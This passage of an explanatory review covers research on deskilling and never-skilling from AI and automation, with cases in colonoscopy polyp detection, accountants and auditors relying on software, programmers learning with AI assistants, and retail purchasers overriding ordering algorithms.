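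Neither study settles whether trainees who learn with the detector fail to develop the skill themselves, known as never-skilling. The Norwegians had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before they started, so they had presumably learned the basics of searching the bowel. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that the detector may be a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until it is taken away.

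### A trial that could separate the explanations

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with the detector and another without it, in random order. This would control for most differences between patients and seasons. But if the detector does cause lasting damage, endoscopists who use it first will still be affected during their period without it, and the comparison will understate the harm.

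A more reliable study would randomly assign clinics to work with or without the detector for a year, then compare endoscopists' unaided performance before and after in both groups. At the Polish detection rates, each group would need more than 800 colonoscopies for a good chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points, and more once the analysis allowed for differences between endoscopists.

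The final test would need an extra step to separate lost skill from lowered vigilance. For a random half of the patients, the researchers would tell the endoscopist in advance that a colleague would re-examine the same bowel straight afterwards and count what she had missed. Everyone tries harder under those conditions, so the researchers should compare her with endoscopists who never had the detector and face the same check. She should do about as well as they do if the detector had only made her less watchful, but worse if she had lost skill. The researchers could also show her short video clips and ask whether each contained an adenoma, which would test her ability to recognise one with little need for sustained attention.

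### Worry, and what hospitals do about it

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health-care workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey did not test anyone's skills, so it can't show that the worry is justified. Lenharo also mentions accountants who forgot routine tasks after years of using automated software, which is closer to deskilling in the strict sense.

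Such a loss could matter because an endoscopist who can't find adenomas herself would have difficulty noticing that the detector has started missing them. She would also struggle if a cyberattack took it offline, a risk that Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire raised when the Polish study came out. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, that new technology has made plenty of old skills obsolete without doing harm, so the loss might not matter much. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist, replied in effect that AI is different because its performance changes over time and people have to supervise it.

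Hospitals have begun adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). Banner Health, an American hospital system, vets every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). There is little evidence yet on which safeguards work, and Mori told Lenharo that no established solution exists.

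The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI off, which Van de Sande and colleagues recommend for qualified staff and Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees. It makes sense for beginners, who can't learn to search a bowel if software always does part of the searching. The Polish results are discouraging for experienced doctors, because the endoscopists worked without the detector in nearly half of their colonoscopies and their unaided detection still fell. If the cause was lowered vigilance, more days without the detector may not help unless somebody also checks what they find on those days.

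Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. But an audit of one endoscopist would be hard to interpret. If she does 100 unaided colonoscopies one year and 100 the next, chance alone will lower her detection rate by six percentage points or more about one time in six. A hospital would have to combine the results of many endoscopists, or wait several years, to tell a real decline from chance.

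## Accountants and auditors whose software knew the procedure

Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who still practiced on days when the polyp detector was off, accountants at a Finnish firm got no practice at one of their tasks for about seven years because software did it from start to finish. When the firm withdrew the software in 2015, they could no longer do the task or explain how it worked.

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe the firm, which they call AccComp. It had nearly 1,000 employees, and one unit did other companies' accounts. The researchers went there in November 2016 to ask how accountants felt about automation in general, and did not expect three experienced accountants to say they were struggling without the software. By September 2020, they had held 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software's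 supplier and one at the national association of accounting firms. They also collected 11 online documents, most of them from the supplier, to check what the software did.

### A task that ran itself

The task was accounting for fixed assets, which are long-lived possessions such as machines and buildings. A company spreads an asset's cost over the years it expects to use it, and each year's share is that year's *depreciation*. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from that in its tax return. For example, a client might buy a machine for €100,000, then record €10,000 of depreciation in its accounts for the first year and claim €25,000 on its tax return. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years. If she forgets, the balance sheet will eventually contain a mismatch, and someone will have to search years of records for its source.

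From 2008, AccComp's accountants only had to enter each asset's price and choose a depreciation method. The software calculated the depreciation, kept track of the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. When the law changed, the supplier updated the software. The software did more than a decision aid does, but the accountants were still legally responsible for the reports.

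The software did the job very well. Queries from the tax office, once a routine part of the work, almost stopped. The accountants had more time for other things and enjoyed their work more.

### What happened when it went

Managers replaced the software because they wanted one general accounting system for the whole firm. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. An earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), reports that the accountants could request features for the new system but did not know what to ask for, because they did not know everything the old software did. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided to leave out, which turned out to be the function that allocated the depreciation differences.

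Nobody made those allocations by hand, because nobody realised they were necessary. Months later, the tax office and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old supplier, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules, who had been the firm's best source of help, had disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

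The accountants then had to figure out how the software had worked. They looked up old clients in a copy that still ran offline, compared its figures with their own and rebuilt its tax form in Excel. They read the software's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm held workshops on example cases and made chamber of commerce courses compulsory. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. But the effort left one accountant, who had previously done mainly general bookkeeping, spending most of her time on fixed assets, which she did not enjoy.

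### How reliance fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern that management theorists call "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy gradually weakens a slower but more lasting one. Their everyday example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping better, and comes to depend on it. At AccComp the problem was that the task was laborious. Accountants could make it easier by doing it attentively, since they became faster with practice, but this took time. The software made it easier at once. The loop then worked as follows:

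1. Because the software saved effort, the accountants relied on it.
2. Because it kept being right, they became complacent, assuming that all was well without checking.
3. They paid less attention to three parts of their job, which the table below describes.
4. Their skill declined, because they forgot what they had known and did not learn new rules.
5. The task would now have been harder to do by hand, so they depended on the software even more.

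| Part of the job | What the accountants were supposed to do | What they did with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the activity | Follow how each figure arose and track the differences | Entered the data and rarely opened the built-in explanations |
| Upkeep of competence | Keep up with changes in tax law | Paid little attention in training, because the supplier would update the software anyway |
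| Checking of output | Make sure each report was correct before filing it | Filed reports as they came and pasted in the suggested answers to the tax office |

A second loop involved the managers. They saw the unit getting more done with fewer errors, so they had no obvious reason to spend money maintaining a skill nobody was using. They encouraged outside training but did not require it, and they never tested what the accountants knew. This gave the accountants even less reason to be attentive.

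The interviews support most of these steps, but they can't show that complacency was essential. People forget procedures they don't practise, and an accountant who had carefully read every report for seven years might still have forgotten how to calculate the figures. The difference matters to a manager because accountants could protect their skill by checking the software's reports properly if inattention was the main cause. If the cause was lack of practice, they would also need to do the calculations for some clients' assets by hand.

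The evidence for the loss is also limited. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced it first-hand, and they described it from memory, although their accounts agreed. Nobody had tested their skills before the software arrived or after it went. Two of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the firm adopted the software, and had never learned the finer points of the task. The 2018 paper also describes an accountant who had never done the task by hand. The team's apparent loss of skill was therefore partly never-skilling.

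### Why nobody noticed

People usually discover they have lost a skill when they try to use it, and these accountants had no reason to try. An accountant who understood a tax report and one who didn't would file the same correct report, so neither the tax office nor their manager could tell them apart. A less reliable product might have exposed the problem earlier, because somebody would have had to correct its mistakes.

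Some of the precautions probably made matters worse. The software could explain its calculations, and the supplier offered telephone support and training, so the accountants felt they could always find out how something worked, but they seldom did. The firm had also made one person responsible for keeping the others up to date, which let everyone else assume that the firm would not lose the knowledge.

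The managers who chose the new system did not realise how much the old one did, and asking the accountants would not have helped, because they did not know either. The supplier did know, so getting a list of every step its software performed would have been an easy precaution before the switch. The case is therefore as much about a badly planned replacement as about lost skill.

### The theory of technology dominance

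Accounting researchers had predicted this kind of loss. In 1998, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the *theory of technology dominance*, partly to explain why large professional firms had all but given up on the expert systems they had praised a decade earlier. Under the theory, technology dominates when control of the decision passes from the professional to the system. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) sets out the original theory and adds to it.

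It starts with when professionals rely on a system:

reliance = f(task expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)

The formula lists the factors that matter, but not how much each one matters. An auditor, who checks a company's accounts, may have to judge whether the company's customers will pay what they owe. A new auditor will tend to rely on the system because she has no method of her own. An experienced auditor will rely on it more if the task is complex, if she has used the system before, and if its reasoning seems to match an expert's (*cognitive congruence*).

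The theory then predicts that reliance will help experts but may harm novices. Somebody has to enter the right facts and notice when the system's result makes no sense, and a novice may be unable to do either. Sutton and colleagues cite an experiment on insolvency decisions in which a system made novices more biased and experts less biased. In another experiment, novices who worked through a fixed list of a company's financial controls made more omission errors, missing more of the weaknesses that were not on the list than novices who had to explore for themselves. According to the extended theory, novices also put their effort into completing the system's steps instead of thinking about the decision, and then mistake what they can do with the system for what they know.

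Novices also have the most to gain from decision aids, which a theory about dominance can obscure. When the suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment were correct, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones. The theory better explains why they had so little expertise to rely on when the suggestions were wrong.

The theory predicts that, over the long term, novices will fail to develop expertise and experts will lose theirs. An expert who can choose when to take part in a decision will do so less and less, especially when she is busy, until she is nearly as easy to mislead as a novice. The profession itself may stagnate, because few people still understand the work well enough to improve it. Sutton and colleagues admit that this last claim is hard to test, since it is unclear how to recognise stagnation.

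Some of the evidence for the extended theory is weaker than Sutton and colleagues suggest. They write that relying on internet searches physically shrinks the part of the brain that stores memories, and cite a 2011 paper in *Science*. But that paper reported experiments on what people remembered, and the experiments involved no brain scans. Sutton and colleagues also treat AccComp as a case in which experts lost their knowledge until they were like "advanced novices", although nobody measured the staff's level of expertise and some of them had never been experts in the task.

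### What auditors know without their software

Large audit firms are a good place to test the theory because their software often sets out what auditors should do next. An *audit support system* holds the firm's procedures, templates and guidance, and can control the order of the audit team's work. A *restrictive* system leaves auditors little choice about which steps to follow. Dowling and Leech (2007), in *Audit support systems and decision aids*, compared the systems of five international firms and developed a way to describe how restrictive each one was. Firms have good reason to use these systems, which make audits more consistent and leave a record for regulators.

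Dowling and Leech (2014), in *A big 4 firm's use of information technology to control the audit*, used interviews and internal documents to study a new audit system at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors liked the system and felt that it helped them do effective audits. According to Sutton and colleagues, junior auditors in this study thought they were better than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could manage without the system. We can't tell from interviews which group was right.

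The most direct evidence comes from Dowling, Leech and Moroney's *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (2008). They asked auditors from three international firms, with about six years' experience on average, to list, without their software, the main business risks in an industry they knew. Those who normally used a system with little decision support listed more of the relevant risks than the others.

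This is better evidence than anyone's opinion of their own skill, but it compares firms as well as software. A firm that trusts its auditors' judgement may choose a less restrictive system and also recruit different people, train them differently and give them harder work. Three firms are too few to separate these effects. The auditors also took the test only once, so the results don't show whether those from restrictive firms had lost knowledge or never acquired it. After only six years in the job, many had probably never done an audit any other way.

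*Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) summarises a later study by Stuart and Prawitt, which compared auditors from a firm with highly formalised procedures with auditors from a firm with less formalised ones. The two groups did equally well on two simple tasks, but those from the formalised firm did worse on two complex ones. If that firm had hired weaker auditors, they might have done worse on the simple tasks too, unless those were so easy that everyone did well. The result is what one would expect if following set procedures teaches people routine work but gives them little practice at judgement.

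Fixed forms can also affect an auditor's decisions even when the auditor has lost no skill. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes how auditors tend to keep last year's risk ratings when those ratings are already filled in on their working papers. The same auditor might give a better rating if the box were blank.

### What auditors say about themselves

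Surveys and interviews can show what auditors believe and how they use their tools, but not what auditors could do without those tools. *Continued use of intelligent decision aids and auditor knowledge* (Axelsen, 2012) found qualitative support for the idea that auditors know less when they depend more on a decision aid and have used it for longer.

Danish auditors were more optimistic. *Digitale beslutningsværktøjer i videnbrancher kan føre til teknologidominans* (van Liempd and Theis, 2022) describes a survey of auditors, from assistants to partners, in firms of all sizes. As the theory predicts, auditors tended to trust digital decision aids more when they had less experience and when the task was complex. Those who used the aids heavily also trusted them more. But respondents generally thought the aids were good for learning and innovation in the profession, though they were slightly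 less positive about the effect on juniors.

Senior auditors and light users were much more worried about deskilling than juniors and heavy users were. This fits the theory's claim that the people most at risk are the least able to see the risk. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that heavy users know the tools better and senior people tend to think poorly of how juniors learn. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to ask auditors how well they expect to do without the aid and then test them without it.

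Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), interviewed 14 people, mostly from large audit firms, about newer AI tools. They found no loss of competence so far. Firms said they were limiting the risk by using AI for narrow tasks, keeping most of it optional and training junior staff in the technology. One firm's platform already had more than 10,000 users in 14 countries.

Half of those interviewed were audit partners, and some described the tools as a way to win and keep clients. They may well be right about how their firms use AI, but they are not well placed to notice juniors gradually losing skills. AccComp's managers would probably have been just as reassuring in 2014.

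### Never learning in the first place

Never-skilling is easier to test than deskilling because researchers can teach people something new instead of waiting years for existing skills to fade. Sutton and colleagues describe an experiment in which some management accountants learned with a computer system that made information easy to find, while others searched printed materials. Those with the system did better on projects during the course, but several weeks later, when nobody could use any materials, they remembered less and performed worse than the others.

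*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar result for AI assistants. Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a programming task that required a software library none of them knew. Only some of the engineers could use an AI assistant for the task, and all of them then took a quiz about the library without AI.

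Engineers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group learned considerably less and saved little or no time. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how engineers used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code, handed over more and more of the work, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged less than 40 per cent. Those who asked for explanations as well as code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged at least 65 per cent, about the same as engineers without AI.

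The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, so the overall gap is good evidence that access reduced learning. The evidence that learning depended on how the engineers used AI is weaker, because the groups had between two and seven members and the engineers chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable from the start. A better test would assign some people to ask only conceptual questions.

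The trial also covered only one session. An engineer who lets AI write her code may still learn the library later, when something breaks and she has to fix it. The risk of never-skilling is greater if she also hands the repairs to AI, and does so for every new library she uses.

Employers could change the software instead of relying on each trainee to use it well. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) have called for systems that teach people while they work, and Arnold and colleagues tested two ways to do this. During a three-day course, 67 novice accounting professionals used a decision aid to work through six client cases based on real ones. For each participant, the aid arranged its information either as experts organise the subject or in a generic layout, and gave explanations either automatically or on request.

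The expert layout and the automatic explanations each led participants to organise their knowledge more like experts. The result for automatic explanations is especially relevant to AccComp, where accountants could ask for explanations but rarely did. But every participant used a decision aid, so the experiment can't show whether any of the designs teaches as much as doing the work by hand.

### When a skill can go

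Not every lost skill is worth saving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of drivers who can't change gear by hand because their cars do it for them. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a more useful one. AccComp's software also produced better tax reports than the accountants had by hand, and the accountants wanted it back. Their team leader said profit margins in the business were so thin that manual work on fixed assets used up almost all of them.

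An audit partner similarly told Seethamraju and Hecimovic that juniors' skills at repetitive tasks "can become obsolete" while they learn new technical ones. But the partner also said that auditors need experience of manual processes to use AI well. A junior who has matched hundreds of invoices to payments has some idea of what a normal invoice looks like, which may later help them spot fraud.

The argument for letting a skill go fails when staff are still responsible for the work. Unlike a driver with an automatic gearbox, who doesn't have to check each gear change, AccComp's accountants had to check each client's tax report and were responsible for it whether or not they understood it. According to the 2018 paper, misconduct in tax reporting can lead to higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

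An accountant may not need the whole skill to notice when software gets something wrong. If she uses a calculator, she no longer has to be quick at long division, as long as she can see that a total is ten times too large. With fixed assets, she could perhaps leave the arithmetic to software if she knew that depreciation differences exist, where they should appear and roughly how large they should be. Knowing this would have been enough to notice that the new system had left them out.

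A firm might also buy the skill when it needs it, as AccComp did when it hired the supplier's consultants. A few weeks of consulting may well cost less than years of training. But this makes the firm dependent on its supplier. It also works only if somebody on the staff can tell when to call for help, and at AccComp clients and the tax office noticed the problem before the staff did.

The head of the unit, who knew the task well, checked whether her staff still understood it by asking an accountant where some of the numbers in a tax report had come from. The accountant said they came from the software's report. Managers can ask this question at any time, but it is most useful while the software is still running and there is time to retrain people.

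## Purchasers who override the ordering system

AccComp's accountants filed their software's reports without checking them. Purchasers' software also does most of the arithmetic, but many purchasers change its answers, and some large studies found that this cost their employers money. The purchasers in these studies are mostly buyers (also called merchants), who choose what a chain of shops will sell, and store managers, who reorder it.

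### From a forecast to a suggested order

An ordering system forecasts how much of a product a shop will sell, then works out how much it needs to buy:

suggested order = expected sales + safety stock − stock in hand or on its way

Expected sales are the sales forecast for the days the order has to last, and *safety stock* is a reserve in case customers buy more than expected. Suppose a shop is expected to sell 6 jars of coffee a day, the order has to last four days, the safety stock is 8 jars and there are 11 on the shelf. The shop needs 24 + 8 − 11 = 21 more jars. Coffee comes in cases of 12, so the system suggests two cases.

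The store manager may be able to step in at several points. If she knows the office next door is about to close for a week, she can lower the forecast to 3 jars a day. The system then calculates that the shop needs 9 jars and suggests one case. She can also leave the forecast alone and change the order from two cases to one, or put it off until another day. Buyers at head office decide earlier whether the shop should stock that coffee.

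The office closure is *private information*, meaning information the purchaser has that isn't in the system. Firms let people override the system mainly so they can use such information, but also so they can catch its mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe pricing algorithms that ran unsupervised. One priced a textbook at $23 million, and a mistake that priced thousands of products at a penny cost many small vendors up to £100,000.

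### Managers, first-year students and a formula

An override helps only if the purchaser's judgement adds something to the calculation. In *Electronic decision support for procurement management*, Snijders, Tazelaar and Batenburg (2003) tested this for one common judgement, the risk that a purchase will run into problems. Purchasing managers and first-year students read short descriptions of real transactions and estimated how likely problems were. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a simple statistical formula, which they tested on transactions they had not used to build it. The formula did better than both groups, and experienced managers did no better than the students.

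The researchers found this hard to believe, so they ran more experiments. In *The myth of purchasing professionals' expertise* (2004), they report the same results and a stranger one, that managers' predictions got worse with experience. *Operational risk assessments by supply chain professionals* (2013) again found that professionals with more expertise often assess risks differently but no better.

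*Five counterintuitive findings in IT-purchasing* (Snijders and Tazelaar, 2005) reports that 78 per cent of the managers in its experiments agreed that experienced purchasers get better at recognising which deals will cause problems. Snijders and Tazelaar also surveyed Dutch firms about 2,236 purchases of computer products and services. Managers' ratings of their own ability to judge such products rose over the years, but the share of purchases with problems also rose, from 57.5 per cent in the 1995 survey to 61.5 per cent in the 2003 survey.

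Purchasing managers may learn so little from experience because the feedback is poor. A manager sees how a modest number of purchases turn out, often months later, and never learns how the suppliers she rejected would have done. The experiments also put managers at some disadvantage, because everyone worked from the same short description, while at work a manager can telephone a supplier's other customers. The experiments therefore measured how well people weigh the facts they have, which is only part of a purchaser's job.

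The best predictions came from combining the formula with the "average expert". The formula captures steady trends, such as risk rising with product complexity, and weighs them consistently. Experts use rules in which the meaning of one fact depends on another. For example, a new supplier may be a minor worry when a firm buys standard printers but a serious one when it buys custom software. A simple formula that adds up separate facts misses this. Each expert also makes her own errors, but averaging the experts' judgments cancels many of them, leaving a judgment closer to the experts' shared knowledge.

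This is different from an override, in which one person's judgement replaces the formula's, errors included.

### What store managers knew about Saturdays

Store managers sometimes know something important that the system leaves out. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined orders for 19,417 item–store combinations (one product in one shop) at five supermarkets. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. If a large delivery arrives on a busy Saturday, staff have to unpack it when the shop most needs them at the tills.

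The system did not include the cost of handling goods in the shop or the extra sales from well-stocked shelves, but the managers took account of both. How often they changed an order depended on things like the available shelf space, the uncertainty of demand and the size of a case compared with average sales.

Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted orders automatically. It did better than the managers, spreading the work more evenly while holding stock for about as long. A busy manager presumably moves some orders and overlooks others, whereas software can apply her reasoning to every product. The useful part of the managers' judgement was what they had in common, as with the average expert.

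If managers keep changing the system's orders in the same way, the firm may do better to change the system. Managers would then need to override it only for one-off events, such as an office closure.

### Ordering less after selling out

Other overrides are harder to defend. A field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), found that store managers repeatedly postponed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it did not. More oddly, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of perishable goods at an upmarket European chain, found that managers were more likely to order less than the system proposed if the product had recently sold out.

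| | Followed the proposal | Ordered less | Ordered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stockout in the past week | 79.3% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| Stockout in the past week | 75.8% | 20.7% | 3.5% |

The study attributes this to *censorship bias*, the mistake of treating sales as if they were demand. Suppose a shop has 20 punnets of strawberries and sells the last one at two o'clock. A good system estimates from the morning's sales that customers would have bought 30, and proposes 30 for the next day. The manager remembers selling 20, thinks the proposal is excessive and orders 22. The shop sells out again, and she still has no sign that customers wanted more.

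Managers also cut orders that were large compared with their usual ones, which is a form of anchoring. Anchoring predicted cuts better than a recent stockout did, but cuts made after a stockout raised the risk of another stockout more than cuts due to anchoring did.

Nobody randomly assigned stockouts or overrides, so some of the cuts may have been sensible. For example, ordering less would be right if a promotion had emptied the shelf and then ended. But if managers had cut orders because they knew demand was about to fall, they should not have run out again so often. The statistical models were also designed to account for managers choosing when to override.

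Even after a stockout, managers accepted about three quarters of the system's proposals. The study measures the harm from changing good proposals but does not show how often managers accepted bad ones.

### A veto for merchants

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested overrides at an American car-parts retailer. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, each car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a typical part sits in stock for around a year. A customer whose car won't start goes elsewhere if the part isn't in stock. The retailer's software predicted demand in each shop from local car registrations, weather and sales histories, and flagged underperforming parts for removal.

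Merchants rejected more than half of these recommendations. Like doctors' override rates for alerts, that figure could not show how many of the rejections were mistakes. So the retailer ran a year-long test on more than 30,000 products. It followed the merchants' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others that the researchers chose at random, so the same part could be available in one town but not in another.

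The overrides reduced profit by 5.77 per cent overall, although they raised it by more than 23 per cent for products new to the market. The net effect was a loss because the vast majority of parts were older. If new products brought in 5 per cent of the profit, for instance, a loss of about 7 per cent on everything else would produce the overall figure.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants did well with new products because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the retailer has few sales from which to forecast. The manufacturer, however, already knows which parts are failing. In interviews, the researchers learned that merchants and suppliers exchanged such information all the time. This explanation is convincing, although the experiment did not test it directly. The merchants may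 have looked good on new parts partly because the software forecast demand for them so badly.

The losses on older parts suggest algorithm aversion. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* mentions earlier experiments that found people reluctant to follow algorithms in financial forecasting, managing operating rooms and predicting how funny others would find a joke. One explanation is that people feel uneasy about a calculation they don't understand. There is also evidence that practitioners are more reluctant than students.

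But a merchant could reject good advice for other reasons. She may have chosen the part herself and not want to admit that it was a poor choice, or she may worry more about angering a customer than about the cost of unsold stock. To test whether merchants disliked the software itself, the retailer could follow the method of Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, label half of the recommendations as a senior colleague's, and compare how often merchants rejected each kind.

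The reason a merchant overrides the ordering system matters to her employer, because a clearer explanation of the forecast might help if she misunderstands it but probably won't persuade her if she is protecting her own choice.

### Changing the forecast instead

Merchants did better when they could change the algorithm's inputs. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran another large experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could adjust the sales forecast for some products before the algorithm decided how to stock the shops, while the system handled other products without their adjustments. The adjustments raised profit by an average of 4.92 per cent.

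The stage at which a purchaser can intervene may matter. Suppose a merchant hears from a supplier that a new brake part is selling faster than the figures indicate. If she can only veto the final decision, she can keep the part in shops where the system would have dropped it, including some where it will rarely sell. If she raises the forecast by 20 per cent, the system recalculates for each shop and keeps the part only where the extra sales justify the shelf space. She contributes what she knows about demand, and the software still makes the comparisons for thousands of parts, which nobody could do by hand.

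However, neither experiment compared a veto with a forecast adjustment. The 2020 trial tested overrides of recommendations to remove parts, while the later one also involved adding them. The difference between a 5.77 per cent loss and a 4.92 per cent gain therefore does not measure what a firm would earn by changing the point at which purchasers intervene.

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a merchant's information is good enough to improve a forecast:

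change in error variance = variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of adjustments and system errors

*Variance* measures how widely a set of numbers is spread. The variance of the merchants' adjustments always adds error to the forecast. The *covariance* is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that were too low and lower those that were too high. The adjustments improve the forecast only if the covariance is negative and its size is more than half the variance of the adjustments.

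Private information alone does not guarantee that an override will improve the forecast. Suppose the forecast for a part is 100 and customers will buy 110. A merchant who raises the forecast to 115 cuts the error from 10 to 5. One who raises it to 125 has also correctly spotted that the forecast was low, but her error is 15. In the experiment, the adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance and their information removed about 4,130, for a net improvement of about 1,770. Hardly any of the gain came from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

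As in the first experiment, merchants knew most about new products. Their adjustments cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for new products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established ones.

Merchants' adjustments affected profit somewhat differently from accuracy. Merchants also increased profit on established products with high margins, and they did better with large suppliers' products even though their adjustments did not clearly make those forecasts more accurate. A ten-unit forecast error costs a firm more on an expensive alternator than on a cheap fuse, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether overrides increase profit.

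### Which overrides to allow

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, or more than 700 products per merchant. All the gain came from the 30 per cent of products that had earned the highest margins the year before. Among the rest, the adjustments either made no clear difference or reduced profit. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 per cent of established products, regardless of margin, so they spent much of their time on adjustments that did not help.

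Kesavan and colleagues' figures imply that if merchants had adjusted only that top 30 per cent, the firm would have made about 7 per cent more from their work. This calculation relies on hindsight, since the researchers already knew which products had benefited. A rule based only on last year's earnings could also stop merchants from adjusting new parts, where their information is most valuable, so a sensible rule would let them adjust those too.

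A firm can also limit overrides only in certain circumstances. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* simulated a rule that stopped managers from ordering less than the system proposed after a recent stockout. The rule reduced the number of repeat stockouts at little extra inventory cost, but a simulation can't show how managers would react. A manager who knew that demand was about to fall would be left with unsold stock, and others might get round the rule by altering the stock count.

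*Against Your Better Judgment*, which combines a survey of 149 forecasters with four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited people's adjustments.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, stopped buyers from overriding its ordering algorithms for some goods. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes a competition at Alibaba's Tmall site between August 2020 and November 2021, in which algorithms placed final orders for some products and human buyers ordered others. The algorithms did best with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes, and during pandemic disruption. Buyers who feared shortages placed larger orders, but their products sold out more often. Large orders take longer to arrive when every retailer is ordering more, and the algorithms accounted for this better than the buyers did.

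By the end, algorithms were reordering more than half of Tmall's products, and the number each buyer managed, once as high as thousands, had fallen by 70 per cent. Buyers kept the fast-moving goods and remained useful for products with frequent promotions and for dealing with suppliers, who may tell a person things they would not enter into a system. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba, which had an interest in the algorithms succeeding, but this division of labour between buyers and algorithms closely resembles the one the car-parts results suggest.

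### Buyers who curate and planners with less to calculate

Ordering software can change who does which part of the work, as well as how well they do it. Valentine and Hinds (2021), in *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis*, describe ten months of observation at an online clothing retailer they call AlgoCo, where more than 200 buyers and planners worked in pairs. The buyer had a feel for coming trends, and the planner adjusted quantities in a spreadsheet to see whether the buyer's idea would meet the pair's targets. A pair might have 20,000 items of plus-size denim to divide among styles, colours, prices and suppliers.

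AlgoCo's data scientists built a tool that recommended how to divide items among styles. At first, buyers found its recommendations comical. It recommended that one buyer put 10,000 items into a single style that she thought "isn't even that good". The tool was working as intended. It was designed to maximise the share of clothes that customers kept, and that style had the best record, but the tool did not account for a shop's need for variety.

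The data scientists responded by letting buyers set constraints, such as requiring 70 per cent of the jeans to be bootcut or 30 per cent to come from one supplier. As when merchants adjust a forecast, the buyer's judgement enters the calculation before the system produces an answer. AlgoCo had previously known only whether a buyer met her targets, but because the constraints were recorded, it could now measure whether her instinct for bootcut jeans had helped.

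A year later, the researchers watched a buying team project the recommended range on a screen and discuss what to change. The team removed some styles because the company wanted to do less business with the supplier, and replaced others because they were planning a pastel season. AlgoCo's staff called this "curating". The tool had no data on either plan, so both changes used private information.

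The data scientists had designed the tool for the buyers, but it took over much of the calculation that had been the planners' main contribution. Buyers had resisted planning separately for different age groups because it multiplied their work, so the data scientists included customers' ages in the calculation without showing them on the screen. Buyers came to expect the tool to take age into account, but they could not see how much it had changed a recommendation, which makes a bad recommendation harder to recognise.

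The tool also gave AlgoCo a reason to change how it divided responsibility among buyers. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, a later account of the same research, explains that the algorithm found better ranges when it could plan across several buyers' areas at once. When men's and women's clothes had separate buyers, for instance, it could not recommend masculine styles for women who would like them. AlgoCo began planning for whole teams to review a joint range. A denim specialist would then help judge dresses and knitwear, where she may be less able to recognize a mistake.

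AlgoCo had more than 100 data scientists and was unusually committed to algorithms, so other retailers may change more slowly. The ethnography is good evidence of how people's work changed, but it did not test whether their judgement got better or worse.

### Whether purchasers lose skill

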